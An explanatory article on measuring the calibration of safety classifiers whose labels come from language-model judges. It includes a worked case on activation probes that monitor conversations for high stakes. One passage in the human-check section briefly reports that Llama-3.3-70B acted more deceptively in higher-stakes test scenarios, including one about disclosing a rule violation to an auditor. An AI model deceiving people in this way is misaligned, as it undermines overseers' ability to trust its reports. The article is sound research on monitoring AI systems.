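# Calibration of classifiers whose labels come from language-model judges

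## What calibration is, and where the judge's labels enter

A binary classifier sorts items into two classes, positive and negative: spam and ordinary mail, harmful requests and harmless ones. Most classifiers first compute a number between 0 and 1 for each item, the predicted risk, which people read as the probability that the item is positive. The classifier is calibrated if that reading is correct: about 70 of every 100 items with a predicted risk of 0.7 turn out positive, and likewise at every other value. In symbols, with $s(X)$ for the predicted risk of an item $X$, and $Y = 1$ if the item is positive,

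$$P(Y = 1 \mid s(X) = p) = p$$

for every $p$ that the classifier produces.

The idea of calibration is older than machine learning, and rain forecasters worked with it decades ago. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) counts 82 ways to measure it. Lane says interest among machine-learning researchers surged after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed examples of deep networks whose probabilities were poorly calibrated.

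A rain forecaster learns $Y$ by waiting a day. For a classifier of harmful messages, someone has to read each message and assign its class. Many developers now give that job to a judge, a large language model prompted to label texts in place of a human. Whether the formula holds depends on the reference label, which is the label used as $Y$, so a classifier can be calibrated against one set of labels and miscalibrated against another.

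### Ten messages and a curve

Suppose a classifier has scored ten messages and, for now, that the reference labels are right. The five harmful messages have predicted risks of 0.12, 0.38, 0.46, 0.70 and 0.90, and the five harmless ones have 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.34 and 0.42. Each score occurs only once, so we can't estimate the proportion of harmful messages at any single score. The usual remedy is to group neighbouring scores into bins, here three of equal width.

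| Bin | Harmful messages | Harmless messages | Mean predicted risk | Observed share of positives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 0.12 | 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.38, 0.46 | 0.34, 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 0.70, 0.90 | none | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.20 |

A calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram, plots the observed share (vertical) against the mean predicted risk (horizontal). This one runs through (0.10, 0.25), (0.40, 0.50) and (0.80, 1.00). Lane recommends placing each point at the mean score of its bin, as here, because the midpoint can mislead when scores cluster near one end of the bin.

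A calibrated classifier has its points on the diagonal. All three points here lie above it, so harmful messages are more common than the scores indicate, and the classifier underestimates risk. This is easy to misread, because a high curve seems to belong to a classifier that gives high scores. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "overprediction" for curves below the diagonal.

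The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number, the average gap with its sign removed, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{s}_b\right|$$

Here $B$ is the number of bins, $n_b$ the number of items in bin $b$, $N$ the total number of items, $\bar{y}_b$ the observed share of positives in the bin and $\bar{s}_b$ its mean predicted risk. For the ten messages, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14. Because every gap has the same sign, the ECE also equals the base rate (the share of positives among all ten messages, 0.50) minus the mean predicted risk (0.36). A classifier that overestimated risk by as much would have the same ECE, so the curve or a signed version of the measure is needed to show the direction of the error. Ten messages are far too few for a real measurement,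 since one different label in the top bin would move its point down by half the height of the plot.

Papers on neural networks often use the name ECE for a different calculation, described in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019). It compares the probability of the model's most likely class with how often that class is correct. With two classes, this can hide errors in predicted risk. For example, one group of messages might have a predicted risk of 0.1 when 20% are harmful, and an equally large group a predicted risk of 0.9 when all are harmful. Predicted risk is 0.1 too low in both. But the model predicts "harmless" for the first group with probability 0.9 and is correct 80% of the time, and it predicts "harmful" for the second with probability 0.9 and is always correct. Both groups fall in the same bin, where the average accuracy is 0.9, so the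 measured error is zero. For a safety classifier, the version to use is the formula above, which compares predicted risk with the share of positives.

### Ranking is a separate matter

Most published evaluations of classifiers report how well the scores separate the classes. The classifier flags every item that scores above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of positive items it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative items it flags. At a threshold of 0.2, the classifier flags four of the five harmful messages and two of the five harmless ones, for a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.4. Plotting the two rates against each other as the threshold moves from 1 down to 0 gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC.

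Dimitriadis and colleagues define AUROC more plainly as the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) writes it as the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive item scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Five harmful and five harmless messages make 25 such pairs. The harmful message at 0.12 scores below the harmless ones at 0.16, 0.34 and 0.42, and the harmful one at 0.38 scores below the harmless one at 0.42. The other 21 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84.

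Halving every score keeps the messages in the same order, so the same 21 pairs are ranked correctly and AUROC is still 0.84. But the mean predicted risk drops to 0.18, while the base rate is still 0.50, and ECE rises from 0.14 to 0.32. Any transformation that keeps the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, so AUROC carries no information about calibration.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking either. If all ten messages get a score of 0.5, ECE is zero, but AUROC falls to 0.5, the value for random guessing. Lane lists this among the known weaknesses of ECE. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes the opposite extreme, a model that scores every negative item just under 0.5 and every positive item just over it. That model ranks perfectly but is badly calibrated.

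### Why a monitor needs probabilities

The ranking is nearly enough for some uses, such as a monitor that scores live interactions and flags some of them for further action. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a monitor that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its first stage is an activation probe, a small classifier that takes the monitored language model's internal activations as input. Since the model computes those activations anyway, the probe costs almost nothing to run, whereas using a second language model to check every conversation could double the bill. The system classifies an interaction as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and harmful if it is above an upper one, and it sends the cases in between to a larger model. Sending 8% of cases to the larger model gave a lower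 error rate than using either the probe or the larger model alone, though the error bars were wide.

Kramár and colleagues choose their decision thresholds on labelled validation data, so halving the scores would halve the thresholds. The scores need to be probabilities once someone uses their numerical values. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed harmful message as a loss of 4. For a message with predicted risk $p$, the expected loss is $1-p$ if we flag it and $4p$ if we ignore it, so the sensible rule is to flag whenever $p$ exceeds 0.2. This rule produces one miss and two false alarms on the ten messages, a total loss of 6. With the halved scores, it produces two misses and one false alarm, a total loss of 9, even though the ranking is unchanged.

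Volume estimates depend on calibration too. The ten predicted risks add up to 3.6 expected harmful messages when there are actually 5, and the halved ones add up to 1.8, which would be a poor basis for deciding how many reviewers to hire. Some developers also use the probabilities directly in training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a probe to estimate the probability that a response meets a given criterion, and includes that probability in the reward signal for another model.

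### From a prompt to a test set

Price is the main reason for using judges. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had people and language models label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. A human label cost about $0.083 and a GPT-5.2 label about $0.001. The model labeled all 25,974 comments in the pool for $28, while human labels for 5,000 comments cost $416. Labeling video costs more, but *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) puts the cost of a judge label at 34% to 51% of a human label's with commercial models, and at 6.8% with models that the platform runs itself. Judges also spare workers hours of reading abuse and let developers relabel everything quickly after revising a guideline.

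The judge's labels can also be good. Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers on GPT-5.2's labels for nearly the whole pool. These did better on a human-labelled test set than classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels, at roughly a tenth of the cost. The comparison used macro-F1, which is calculated from the final yes-or-no decisions, so it doesn't show whether the scores were calibrated.

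A developer first writes a definition of what counts as positive and puts it in a prompt with the text to be labeled. Hakimi and colleagues split their definition into two yes-or-no questions, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively, and a comment is positive only if both answers are yes. Other developers ask for a score from 1 to 10, label low scores negative and high scores positive, and discard the middle. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. *GLiGuard* (2026) combines human and model labels, using human labels for whether a text is safe and GPT-4.1 only to sort the unsafe texts into 14 kinds of harm.

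A cheaper classifier then learns from these labels. Training typically minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest, on average, when the predicted risk equals the share of positive labels among similar items. Here, that is the share the judge would label positive. The developer also needs a labelled test set, and in the cheapest version of the pipeline the same judge labels it. The calibration curve then plots predicted risk against the share of items the judge labelled positive.

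The judge can affect the result at four places, beginning with the training labels. Hakimi and colleagues' judges marked between 21.8% and 32.0% of the same pool of comments as hostile, depending on the model and the prompt. GPT-5.2 alone marked 21.8% when given the two questions and 30.2% when given a single overall question. Classifiers trained on these two sets of labels will tend to give different risks.

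Filtering determines which items the curve describes. Discarding texts scored in the middle of a 1-to-10 scale removes the borderline cases, so the curve holds only for clear ones. Hakimi and colleagues instead filtered by topic, using a Llama model to select 25,974 comments on immigration from about 278,000. They had GPT-5.2 check 500 of the rejected comments, and it found none that belonged in the pool, though they note that a human check would be stronger.

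Changing the test labels moves the curve up or down even if the classifier stays the same. If the classifier's predicted risks on that pool averaged 21.8%, the average would match the rate of positive labels from the two-question prompt but be 8.4 percentage points below the rate from the single question.

The last place the judge's labels enter is recalibration, which fits a map from the classifier's scores to corrected probabilities after training. Platt scaling, a common method, takes the classifier's raw output $z$, before it is converted to a probability, and replaces the predicted risk with $\sigma(az + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to held-out labels. If those labels are wrong, the correction will be wrong too. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, worked largely with medical images and found calibration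 methods more susceptible to wrong labels than network training is. This is a reason to use scarce human labels for recalibration before using them for training.

### The judge's own confidence

Much of the literature on "calibrating LLM judges" concerns the judge's confidence in its own verdicts rather than the confidence of a classifier that uses them as labels. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) study whether verdicts a judge gives with, say, 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. They get the confidence by asking the judge, by sampling several verdicts and counting how many agree, or by training a probe on the judge's activations. Judges tend to be overconfident when asked. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge on questions with checkable answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.131 for the stated confidence and 0.025 for the probe.

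Research on the calibration of language-model judges shares almost all its vocabulary, including probes, with research on classifiers that judges label, but it tests the judge's verdicts against an outside standard, such as a known answer or a human preference. When a judge labels a classifier's test set, its verdicts become the standard. Good calibration of the judge does not make these labels safe to use, since a judge that is 90% confident and correct 90% of the time still mislabels one item in ten. Converting the verdicts to plain positive or negative labels also discards the judge's confidence, so a verdict at 55% counts for as much in the calibration curve as one at 99%.

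## A worked case: probes for high-stakes conversations, labelled by GPT-4o

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect high-stakes conversations, which they define as those where the context indicates that a language model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. Examples include asking a general-purpose chatbot for medical or investment advice. The definition depends on the situation, not the quality of the answer, so a conversation can be high-stakes even if the model handles it perfectly.

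The study came out of the research programme LASR Labs and appeared at NeurIPS 2025. GPT-4o wrote the training texts, scored them, and labelled the test texts. The paper also includes calibration curves and a small human check of the labels, so we can examine what the curves measure.

### Training texts written by GPT-4o

When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high- and low-stakes messages, the results relied too heavily on a few words that signalled the stakes. They therefore split the task into two steps. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, for a given topic, type of person and kind of impact. For example, given the environment, teachers and students, and permanent harm, it described a class that discovers a chemical plant discharging untreated waste into the sea, and a class that is losing interest in its compost bin. It then wrote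 a message that someone in each situation might send, keeping the two messages as similar as possible. The prompts varied the tone, length, style and language (English, Hindi, German or French).

GPT-4o also rated each message's stakes and its own confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped messages with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. They then trained a simple classifier on word counts and removed the messages containing the words that most confounded the two classes. About 8,000 messages remained.

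The word-count classifier reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, with "crisis" and "emergency" among the best predictors of high stakes and "minor" and "whiskers" among the best predictors of low stakes. The finished probes can still be misled by individual words. One probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, then changed its answer when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". A phrase like "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a serious situation.

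### How the probes compute a risk

Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers at each of its 80 layers. The probes read these lists at layer 31, which McKenzie and colleagues chose by cross-validation on the synthetic data. Write $a_s$ for the list belonging to token $s$, in a text of $S$ tokens. The simplest of the successful designs, the mean probe, computes

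$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\theta^{\top}a_s\right)$$

where $\theta$ is a list of 8,192 learned weights and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each token gets a score $\theta^{\top}a_s$, and the probe converts the average score to a predicted risk.

The attention probe uses a weighted average, so that some tokens count for more:

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{s=1}^{S} w_s\,\theta_v^{\top}a_s\right), \qquad w_s = \frac{e^{\theta_q^{\top}a_s}}{\sum_{t=1}^{S} e^{\theta_q^{\top}a_t}}$$

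$\theta_v$ scores the tokens and $\theta_q$ determines their weights. The softmax probe is similar but uses the same learned parameters for both. Three other designs, which relied on the last token or on the highest-scoring part of the text, did worse overall, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation.

The attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the conversation through Llama-3.3-70B again with a monitoring prompt needs about 140 billion.

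### Six test sets and one labelling prompt

The researchers tested the probes on six existing datasets that look quite different from the synthetic messages, which average 99 tokens.

| Dataset | Texts | Test items | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations between users and a chatbot, including harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 |
| Aya Redteaming | Multilingual prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 1,513 | 23 |
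| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 | 804 |
| MT Samples | Transcribed medical reports | 604 | 785 |
| Mental Health | Social-media posts, many about mental health conditions | 540 | 170 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 |

Four of the datasets also have a development portion, which the researchers used to compare probe designs and choose prompts for the competing language-model monitors. They used Aya Redteaming and Mental Health only for the final test.

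None of these datasets came with stakes labels, so McKenzie and colleagues drew roughly 1,000 to 4,000 texts from each source and had GPT-4o return a short reason and scores from 1 to 10 for stakes and confidence. They discarded texts with a stakes score of 4 to 7 and those with low confidence. They labelled the remaining texts "low-stakes" if they scored 1 to 3 for stakes and "high-stakes" if they scored 8 to 10, then removed texts from the larger class until the two classes were about equal.

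A text with a stakes score of 9 and a confidence of 9 counts as positive, and a text with a stakes score of 6 is discarded however confident GPT-4o was. It's less clear whether a text with a stakes score of 2 and a confidence of 7 is kept, because the main text and the labelling appendix give a confidence cutoff of 8, but the step-by-step account of the evaluation sets gives 6. If 6 is correct, the test labels include some that GPT-4o was less sure of than any in the training set.

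In a very short prompt, the researchers ask GPT-4o to analyse "if the situation given by the user is high-stakes" and to use its prior knowledge. The prompt defines 1 as extremely low-stakes and 10 as extremely high-stakes, but it doesn't include the researchers' definition of "high-stakes" or any examples. In both the training and test sets, "high-stakes" therefore means whatever GPT-4o takes it to mean. The test sets are also artificial, with no borderline conversations and equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes ones.

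### Good ranking, with limits at low false-positive rates

The attention probe has a mean AUROC of about 0.916 over the six test sets, compared with more than 0.99 on unseen synthetic messages. The strongest competitor is Llama-3.3-70B itself, prompted to classify the conversation. McKenzie and colleagues report its mean AUROC as 0.929 in one appendix and 0.970 in another, so the size of its lead over the probe is uncertain.

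The probes look weaker when false alarms must be rare. When the threshold is set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe detects about 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor about 55%. The researchers conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language-model monitors should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They see the probes as a first filter, for which a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% could be acceptable because a check that uses more compute would follow.

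In a July 2025 summary on LessWrong, McKenzie and colleagues report that training on 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 examples raised it above 0.97. GPT-4o labelled those examples too, so some of the gain could come from learning how GPT-4o applies the concept to that dataset, rather than from identifying high-stakes conversations more accurately. AUROC against GPT-4o's labels can't distinguish between these explanations.

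### Reading the calibration curves

An appendix shows the calibration results in three plots, for the attention, softmax and mean probes, with one curve per dataset. Most curves lie above the diagonal, and McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes "consistently under-estimate the stakes of an interaction relative to our GPT-4o judge". The qualifier about the judge is essential because GPT-4o supplied every reference label in the plots.

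The text of the appendix doesn't give an ECE or any other number for the size of the gap. The caption describes the vertical axis as the "observed mean stakes rating", whereas an ordinary calibration curve shows the observed share of positives. The two are the same if high-stakes items count as 1 and low-stakes items as 0. The researchers probably used this coding, since they treat the diagonal as perfect calibration.

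But GPT-4o's ratings in this study are numbers from 1 to 10, and the curves would look different if they showed the average rating divided by 10 instead of the fraction of high-stakes items. After filtering, low-stakes items would contribute between 0.1 and 0.3 each and high-stakes items between 0.8 and 1, say 0.2 and 0.9 on average. In a bin with a predicted risk of 0.3 where 30% of items are high-stakes, the probe is perfectly calibrated, but the mean rating would be 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41, well above the diagonal. With these numbers, a perfectly calibrated probe would have a curve above the diagonal for every predicted risk below two-thirds. The researchers have released the labelled datasets and code, so anyone who wants to use the size of the offset should first recompute the curves to rule this out, which would be simple.

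On the ordinary reading, the curves are decent evidence of an offset relative to GPT-4o. The offset appears across several datasets and in all three probe designs, so it is unlikely to come from how one probe averages its tokens. But the designs share the same training data, layer and judge, so their results are far from independent confirmations.

MTS Dialog and Mental Health have the worst curves. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the MTS Dialog result to the small number of items in each bin, which is plausible for a test set of 86. For Mental Health, they note that the probes also rank poorly compared with the other monitors, and suggest that the probes never robustly learned what high-stakes means in this dataset.

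In the error analysis, the probes gave many false positives on Mental Health, both on very short posts such as "What's the schedule?" and on longer posts about depression with some polite or optimistic wording. On ToolACE, they gave many false negatives, because the stakes often depend on where the system is deployed. For example, looking up a stock price is normally routine, but it is high-stakes when the system belongs to a trading firm. False positives push a calibration curve down and false negatives push it up, so a single correction applied to every dataset could improve some curves and make others worse.

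The paper doesn't identify the cause of the general offset. The move from short synthetic messages to real conversations is an obvious possible cause, but the researchers show no calibration curve for unseen synthetic messages, which would show whether the offset existed before the move. A change of judge can't explain it, because GPT-4o scored both the training and the test texts with the same prompt, although it may apply its standard differently to a medical report than to a message it wrote itself.

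Switching to a language-model monitor wouldn't avoid the problem. McKenzie and colleagues found that most of the models they prompted or fine-tuned for the same task were relatively poorly calibrated. In their two-stage system, they worked around the probe's miscalibration by sending the larger model conversations that scored near the median rather than near 0.5. In their LessWrong summary, they describe the miscalibration as tolerable for filtering but say it needs to be corrected before anyone uses the scores for decisions that directly affect users.

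### What the human check covers

McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may simply have learned to copy GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes". They defend the labels partly by comparing them with deceptive behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B. On two sets of test scenarios, Llama was more deceptive where GPT-4o rated the stakes higher. But two others showed no clear relation, and in one, where Llama could disclose a possible rule violation to an auditor, the relation was negative. The researchers call these results very unclear. Even a strong correlation would show only that the labels track something useful, not that GPT-4o labels the right proportion of conversations as high-stakes.

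The better evidence is a comparison with human labels. The study's main contributors scored a random sample of each dataset on a scale of 1 to 10, with two people scoring each item. The researchers then converted the scores to high- or low-stakes labels using a threshold of 5.

| Dataset | Agreement between two annotators | Agreement between annotator and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 80.0% | 88.6% |
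| MT Samples | 85.0% | 93.2% |
| MTS Dialog | 78.4% | 83.8% |
| ToolACE | 79.5% | 87.2% |
| Aya Redteaming | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Mental Health | 84.6% | 92.3% |
| Average | 77.6% | 86.7% |

The paper reports 20 items per dataset, but agreement on 20 items can only be a multiple of 5%, and the 78.38% reported for MTS Dialog requires at least 37 items. Perhaps each of the four lead authors scored 20 items per dataset, with two people on every item. That would make 40 items, which fits most of the figures. Either way, the samples are small. For Aya Redteaming, agreement between annotators is 58%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 21 percentage points.

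People may have agreed with GPT-4o more often than with each other because its labels are close to a consensus from which individual annotators sometimes differ. The figures are consistent with this explanation. If each annotator differs from GPT-4o's label on 13.3% of items, independently of the other annotator, the two agree when both match GPT-4o or both differ from it. This happens with probability 0.867² + 0.133² = 0.77, almost exactly the observed average. The filter probably also raises agreement with GPT-4o, since its remaining scores are all far from the threshold, while two people who give the same text a 5 and a 6 can end up with different labels.

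In Mental Health, annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 92.3% of labels, so careless labelling probably doesn't explain the poor curve there. GPT-4o's labels are most open to dispute in Aya Redteaming. Many of that dataset's prompts require cultural background knowledge, and annotators' scores were on average further from GPT-4o's (2.35 points) than from each other's (2.12). The probes still beat every other monitor on this dataset except those built on Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that language models differ in how they judge the stakes in such fuzzy cases.

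This is reassuring as a check on the labels, although the annotators had designed the study. It doesn't show whether the probes underestimate risk by human standards, because the agreement figures don't show whether people or GPT-4o gave the higher ratings. GPT-4o labelled half of each balanced test set high-stakes. If people disagree with 13% of its labels, the share they consider high-stakes could be anywhere from 37%, if only GPT-4o considers the disputed texts high-stakes, to 63%, if only people do. A probe with a mean predicted risk of 0.42 would underestimate risk relative to GPT-4o, but relative to people it could do anything from overestimating risk by 5 percentage points to underestimating it by 21. The average differences between scores don't show the direction of disagreement either, since the researchers report them without their sign.

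## Calibrated to the judge or calibrated to the truth

McKenzie and colleagues' probes may underestimate risk by GPT-4o's standard but overestimate it by people's. We therefore have to decide what a classifier's predicted risk should match before we ask whether the classifier is calibrated.

### Three targets for the same number

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. A judge might label the message harmful because a full answer explains how to produce a toxic gas. A human moderator might label it harmless because most people who ask want to avoid an accident. Neither label shows whether anyone is actually harmed. A predicted risk of 0.3 could mean that the judge would label 30 of 100 such messages harmful, that a human moderator would, or that 30 of 100 lead to actual harm.

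The right calibration target depends on how the classifier is used. If it is a first stage that saves calls to the judge, it should predict the judge's labels and be tested against them. If it replaces human moderators, it should predict their labels. Estimating how much damage a product causes requires data on real outcomes, which developers seldom see because users rarely report what happened after the conversation.

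Even when an outcome can be observed, a judge may be needed to label it. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to estimate, from the first few tokens of a chatbot's response, the probability that the finished response will be unsafe. They sample 16 continuations from each starting point to measure how often the response becomes unsafe. But another model, CalibEval, labels the continuations, so the classifier learns the probability that CalibEval will label a response unsafe.

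Below, an item's true label means the human label or real outcome that matters for the job.

### From the true curve to the judge's curve

Take all the items with predicted risk $s$, and let $m(s)$ be the share that are truly positive. The judge's positive labels come from two places. It correctly labels some of the truly positive items, at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and wrongly labels some of the truly negative ones, at a rate of one minus its specificity. Writing $q(s)$ for the share it labels positive, we get

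$$q(s) = \mathrm{Se}\cdot m(s) + (1-\mathrm{Sp})\,(1-m(s)) = (1-\mathrm{Sp}) + (\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)\,m(s).$$

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses the same relation for human annotators. The relation assumes that the judge's errors depend only on the true class. Among harmless messages, for example, the judge must be as likely to mislabel one that the classifier scored 0.1 as one that it scored 0.8.

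If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the formula becomes $q(s) = 0.05 + 0.85\,m(s)$. A classifier that is perfectly calibrated to the truth has $m(s) = s$, so its curve against the judge's labels is the line $0.05 + 0.85s$. The line starts at 0.05, crosses the diagonal at $s = 1/3$ and ends at 0.90, so the classifier seems to underestimate risk below one-third and overestimate it above. If its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its ECE against the judge is 0.042, even though its true calibration error is zero.

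A developer who trusts this curve will recalibrate the classifier, moving a correct 0.90 down to 0.815 and a correct 0 up to 0.05. Hanada and Futami found that this kind of damage can happen with real annotators. They used CIFAR-10N, in which each photograph has an original label and three more labels from different people. They recalibrated an image model's probability that a photograph shows an animal rather than a vehicle. Fitting the scores to the average of the three labels reduced ECE against those labels from 0.028 to 0.0045 but increased ECE against the original labels.

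The formula can also be inverted. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated to this judge, the true share at each score $s$ is $(s - 0.05)/0.85$, so items with a predicted risk of 0.05 have a true risk of zero. Methods that invert the formula need good estimates of the judge's error rates.

Without those rates, a judge-based curve is ambiguous. As Hanada and Futami point out, an excess of positive labels can come from a classifier that underestimates risk or from a labeller that assigns positive labels too readily. Huang and colleagues report that, on a balanced set of chatbot responses, GPT-5 labelled 99.6% of the unsafe ones unsafe, but also 41.4% of the safe ones, with the dataset's own annotations as the reference. Inserting these rates in the formula gives the line $0.414 + 0.582s$, which stays above the diagonal until $s$ reaches 0.99, so a classifier perfectly calibrated to the annotations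 would seem to underestimate risk at almost every score.

The GPT-4o-labelled probes have curves of roughly that shape, but GPT-4o also labelled their training data, so its strictness alone wouldn't explain the gap.

### Rare positives

The judge's false positives matter most when actual positives are rare. Take 100,000 messages, of which 1%, or 1,000, are harmful. The judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 finds 900 of them. It also labels 5% of the 99,000 harmless messages harmful, which adds 4,950. In total it marks 5,850 messages, or 5.85%, as harmful, but only about 15% of those are. A classifier calibrated to this judge has a mean predicted risk of 5.85% on these messages, nearly six times the true rate.

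The judge's accuracy here is 95%, because it labels the great majority of harmless messages correctly. A balanced test set would not reveal the problem either. When 50% of messages are harmful, the same judge marks 47.5% as harmful, which is slightly too few. Its false positives and false negatives cancel only when one-third of the messages are harmful, which is where the line above crosses the diagonal. For them to cancel at a base rate of 1% with the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.9%.

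A larger test set makes the estimate of 5.85% more precise but brings it no closer to 1%. Taking the majority label from several judges helps if they make independent mistakes, but three such judges with these error rates would still mark about 1,690 of the 100,000 messages as harmful, which is 69% too many. Hanada and Futami likewise note that neither more data nor majority voting removes the bias in general. The real improvement would be smaller, because three judges built on similar models, or one model asked three times, will tend to make the same mistakes.

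### When the classifier copies the judge's mistakes

The formula does not hold if the judge's errors depend on the score as well as the true class. This happens when the same features of a text mislead both the judge and the classifier.

Suppose a judge is too strict on medical questions. Of 10,000 messages, 2,000 are medical questions, and 10% of messages are harmful in both the medical and non-medical groups. The judge labels every message correctly except 600 of the 1,800 harmless medical questions, which it labels harmful. Together with the 200 medical questions that are harmful, this means it labels 40% of medical questions harmful. For simplicity, assume that a classifier trained on these labels can recognise only the topic. It learns to give medical questions a risk of 0.40 and all other messages a risk of 0.10.

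| Messages | Predicted risk | Share the judge labels harmful | Share truly harmful | True share according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Both points lie exactly on the diagonal, so ECE against the judge is zero. But for medical questions, the classifier and the judge both put the share of harmful messages at four times its true value, so ECE against the truth is 0.06. The gap is larger for ranking. AUROC is 0.68 against the judge's labels and 0.5 against the true ones, because the classifier has learned only the judge's bias on medical questions.

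Over all 10,000 messages, the judge has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.933. Inverting the formula with these values gives an estimated true share of 36% for medical questions and 4% for the rest. The overall average of 10% is correct, but the estimates for both groups are wrong. Comparing human labels with the classifier's scores separately for each topic would reveal the error.

If the same judge labels the training and test data, some shared error is likely. Training rewards the classifier for reproducing any of the judge's mistakes that it can predict from the text. Only the unpredictable mistakes behave as the formula assumes. Human annotators can violate this assumption too. Hanada and Futami note that the errors in CIFAR-10N depend on image features.

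Testing with a different judge helps only if that judge doesn't share the classifier's biases, and some biases seem common among safety models. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. In one experiment, they asked three versions of Meta's Llama Guard to classify a response consisting of a single space. The average probability of "safe" was about 63% when the user's prompt was safe, but between 16% and 29% when it was unsafe. The models were partly classifying the prompt rather than the response. If a judge has the same bias, its labels will agree with the classifier's mistakes.

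Harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito, are another likely source of shared error. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on PHTest, a collection of such prompts. WildGuard classified 77% of them correctly, and a small model from IBM's Granite Guardian family only 28%. Both models therefore make mistakes on these prompts, but the figures don't show whether they fail on the same ones. The more their errors overlap, the more misleading it could be to check one model against the other.

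### Is it enough that people agree with the judge?

Developers often defend judge labels by pointing to human agreement. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. For concepts such as "harmful" or "high-stakes", human judgement is the standard.
2. People disagree with each other, so the most we can ask of any labeller is to agree with a person as often as another person would.
3. The judge does that.
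4. So its labels are as good as a human's, and a classifier calibrated to the judge is calibrated to human judgement.

Some judges do seem to meet the standard. GPT-4o exceeded it in McKenzie and colleagues' small human check. The evidence is less favourable in *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models assess their own limits. *MIRROR* measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.743 between one of the benchmark's authors and the automated labels on 220 items, and ranged from 0.765 to 0.916 between pairs of human raters. The comparison is rough because the figures for human raters come from a different set of 600 items. *MIRROR* also attributes all 35 disagreements on the 220 items to parsing errors rather than wrong labels.

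A judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still be a poor calibration target, because the agreement rate combines missed harmful messages and false flags, which have opposite effects on the calibration curve. Consider 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. Each human annotator finds 80 of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones, marking 100 in total. The judge finds all 100 harmful messages and wrongly flags 30 harmless ones, marking 130 in total. If everyone's mistakes are independent, two humans agree on 92.9% of messages, and a human and the judge agree on 93.1%. Yet a classifier calibrated to the judge gives a mean risk of 13%, while the true rate and the rate in the human labels are both 10%.

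Real errors can be more lopsided than that. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-5 agreed with the annotations on 79.1% of responses, slightly more often than McKenzie and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other. The tasks differ, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but an agreement rate near 80% can look respectable even when the judge labels two-fifths of safe responses unsafe.

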